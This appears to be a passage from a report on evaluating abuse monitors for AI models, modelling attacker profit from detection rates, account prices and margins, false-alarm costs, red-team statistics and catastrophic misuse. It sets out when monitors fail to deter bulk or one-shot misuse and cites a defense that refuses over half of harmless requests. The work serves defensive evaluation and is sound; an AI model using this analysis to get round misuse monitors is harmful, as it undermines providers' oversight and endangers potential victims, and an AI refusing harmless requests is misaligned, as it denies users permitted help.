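The monitor doesn't deter targeted fraud anywhere in the range. It deters the bulk operation in most of its range, but not if the attacker earns more than about three cents per request and can get accounts for $1. If every combination of margin and account price were equally likely, the attacker would have about a 4% chance of making money. But attackers look for cheap accounts and profitable work, so the evaluator shouldn't use 4% as the actual probability. A few test purchases would show whether $1 accounts are available.

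The 3% is uncertain too. If the red team sent 100 independent requests and the monitor caught three, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, at 95% confidence. To see which input matters most, the evaluator can start from a middle case and change one input at a time. With a two-cent margin and $2 accounts, the bulk attacker loses $1.35 per account:

| Input changed | Range | Attacker's profit per account |
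|---|---|---|
| Margin | $0.01 to $0.05 | −$1.68 to −$0.38 |
| Account price | $5 to $1 | −$4.35 to −$0.35 |
| Detection rate, from 100 test requests | 8.5% to 0.6% | −$1.78 to $1.31 |
| Detection rate, from 1,000 test requests | 4.3% to 2.0% | −$1.55 to −$1.02 |

The account price moves the result by the most dollars, but only the detection rate can turn the loss into a profit on its own. The evaluator should therefore improve that estimate first, and 900 more test requests would probably be enough. (They should come from many accounts, because 1,000 requests from one account reveal little about how the monitor treats others.)

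More testing for the targeted fraud would waste money, because the provider already knows that it needs a stronger defense. With a $5 margin and accounts that cost $2 each, the fraudster makes about $160 per account at a 3% detection rate and still makes about $52 at 8.5%.

### Better detection or more expensive accounts

The attacker breaks even when

m = a × q/(1 − q)

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the odds of detection, so doubling those odds has the same effect as doubling the account price. If a bulk attacker has a five-cent margin, accounts cost $1, and the detection rate is 3%, the provider can stop the attacker by raising either the detection rate to 4.8% or the account price to $1.62.

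Which option is cheaper depends mostly on the cost of flagging honest customers. Suppose these customers send 100 million requests a month, and raising the detection rate to 5% flags one more honest request in every 100,000. Reviewers then have 1,000 more flags to check each month, which costs $4,000 at $4 each. If they wrongly close 50 accounts and each customer was worth $50, that adds $2,500, for a total of $6,500 a month.

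The provider could instead raise the account price to $1.65 by refusing the cheapest phone numbers. If 300 honest people a month give up as a result, the provider loses $15,000. Better detection is cheaper here, but it would cost $19,500 if the stricter setting flagged three additional honest requests per 100,000 rather than one.

The targeted fraudster with a $5 margin and $2 accounts is much harder to stop. The provider would need either a 71% detection rate or accounts that cost about $162, which means raising either the odds of detection or the account price 81-fold. Raising both ninefold may be easier, and would mean catching 22% of requests and increasing the account price to $18. Tracing connections between accounts could replace the price increase if each catch closed nine accounts.

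### How strict a monitor can be

Abuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a very low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose attackers send 10,000 requests alongside the 100 million honest ones. A monitor that catches 3% of the abuse flags 300 of the attackers' requests. If it also flags one honest request in 100,000, reviewers get another 1,000 flags, and more than three-quarters of the flags they read are false alarms. At $4 a flag, each real catch costs about $17. The 5% false-alarm rate that Alfano and colleagues allowed their classifier would produce five million false alarms a month, which would cost $20 million to review. At that rate, flags can trigger a second automatic check, but having a person review every one is impractical.

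*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these drawbacks for 11 defenses on six small open models. The most effective defense overall has the model examine a request before answering it. On Google's Gemma 2, it blocked all the unsafe requests in the test but also refused more than half of a set of harmless requests chosen to contain alarming words. Ordinary customers would therefore get fewer refusals. Defenses that process each request several times cost the most to run.

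Some providers accept many false alarms where the possible harm is great enough, though the same strictness would be hard to justify against spam. Anthropic says it knew its biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would block many legitimate requests, and chose them because misuse could be catastrophic. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the customer still gets an answer. Even so, Anthropic advises on its help page against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research, which amounts to giving up those customers for now.

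A provider can reduce the burden by choosing carefully what to block. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) weighs how much an answer would help an attacker against how often legitimate users ask for it. Blocking answers that attackers value highly and legitimate users seldom need reduces the attacker's profit margin the most for each customer the provider loses.

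Keeping a safeguard secret is another way to limit false alarms, but customers may object. Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against some work on developing AI models. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After complaints, it apologized, made the safeguards visible, and told Fortune (2026) that customers might see more false alarms while it refined them. In the profit equation, a visible refusal can lower F, because the attacker learns at once which attempts have failed. But an honest customer who doesn't know about a safeguard can't work around it or complain.

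### Misuse that has to succeed only once

The monitor that ruins most bulk operations lets 97% of first requests through, so it is almost useless against someone who needs only one answer. Average profit also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A fraudster's earnings are somewhat related to his victims' losses, but someone who sets out to kill people may earn nothing.

Past averages are no better a guide. *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes van der Merwe's 2026 study of cyberattacks on the US power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The record of smaller attacks is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a catastrophic one is.

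Adding catastrophes to the expected harm can hide them. Suppose that fraud through a model costs victims $5 million a year, and that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of misuse that does $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $15 million a year, but the actual harm will almost always be about $5 million. Suppose the provider then moves reviewers from biology to fraud, which halves fraud but raises the chance of the catastrophe to 1.5 in 1,000. Abuse reports and victim losses fall, but the expected harm rises to $17.5 million.

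Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the average harm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti (2026), gives both figures. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare exploits that the worst worms need. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, but having both figures lets readers see how much of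 the concern is about a single event.

A red team provides weak evidence about such events. Suppose it makes 300 independent attempts to get everything an attacker would need from the model, and all of them fail. The true chance of success could still be as high as 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. If 20 people a year make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds that year could be as high as 87%. To show with the same confidence that this yearly chance is below 1%, the red team would need about 60,000 failures in a row. The evaluator will have to rely partly on evidence from outside the model, such as how hard it is to obtain the materials, and should explain how much of the conclusion depends on that evidence.

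Sometimes it is right to give no number. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a safe limit, so they set out the steps an attacker would have to complete and what evidence was missing. For each catastrophic scenario, an evaluator can report the attacker's assumed skill and budget, the chance that one such attacker succeeds, the number who might try in a year and the chance that at least one succeeds. If the evidence doesn't support one of these, it is better to leave it blank than to use a figure for fraud.

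### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers need costs, times and outcomes to check an evaluation. The method behind a working bypass should go only to the provider. A useful report gives:

- the attacker's motive, skill, budget and best alternative;
- low, middle and high values for the margin, account price and detection rate, with the source and date of each and a clear label on guesses;
- the number of test requests, and how many of the catches led to a ban;
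- the full cost of finding a bypass, including labor, lost accounts and searches that found nothing;
- how long each bypass worked, and what share of attackers had returned after a day, a week, a month and three months;
- how much abuse moved elsewhere, or a statement that nobody measured it;
- false alarms, review costs and lost customers at the same setting that produced the detection rate;
- catastrophic misuse, separately from everything else;
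- who paid the red team, and whether its members stood to gain from the result.

The most common errors don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Counting every flag as a ban | The monitor looks too strong |
| Using one average detection rate for very different accounts | The monitor looks too strong |
| Treating attackers who moved elsewhere as deterred | The monitor looks too strong |
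| Using victims' losses as the attacker's revenue | The monitor looks too weak |
| Combining the cheapest accounts with the detection rate for the most durable ones | The monitor looks too weak |
| Measuring recovery time only among attackers who returned | Attackers look too quick to adapt |
| Averaging catastrophic misuse with fraud | A rare disaster disappears into the total |
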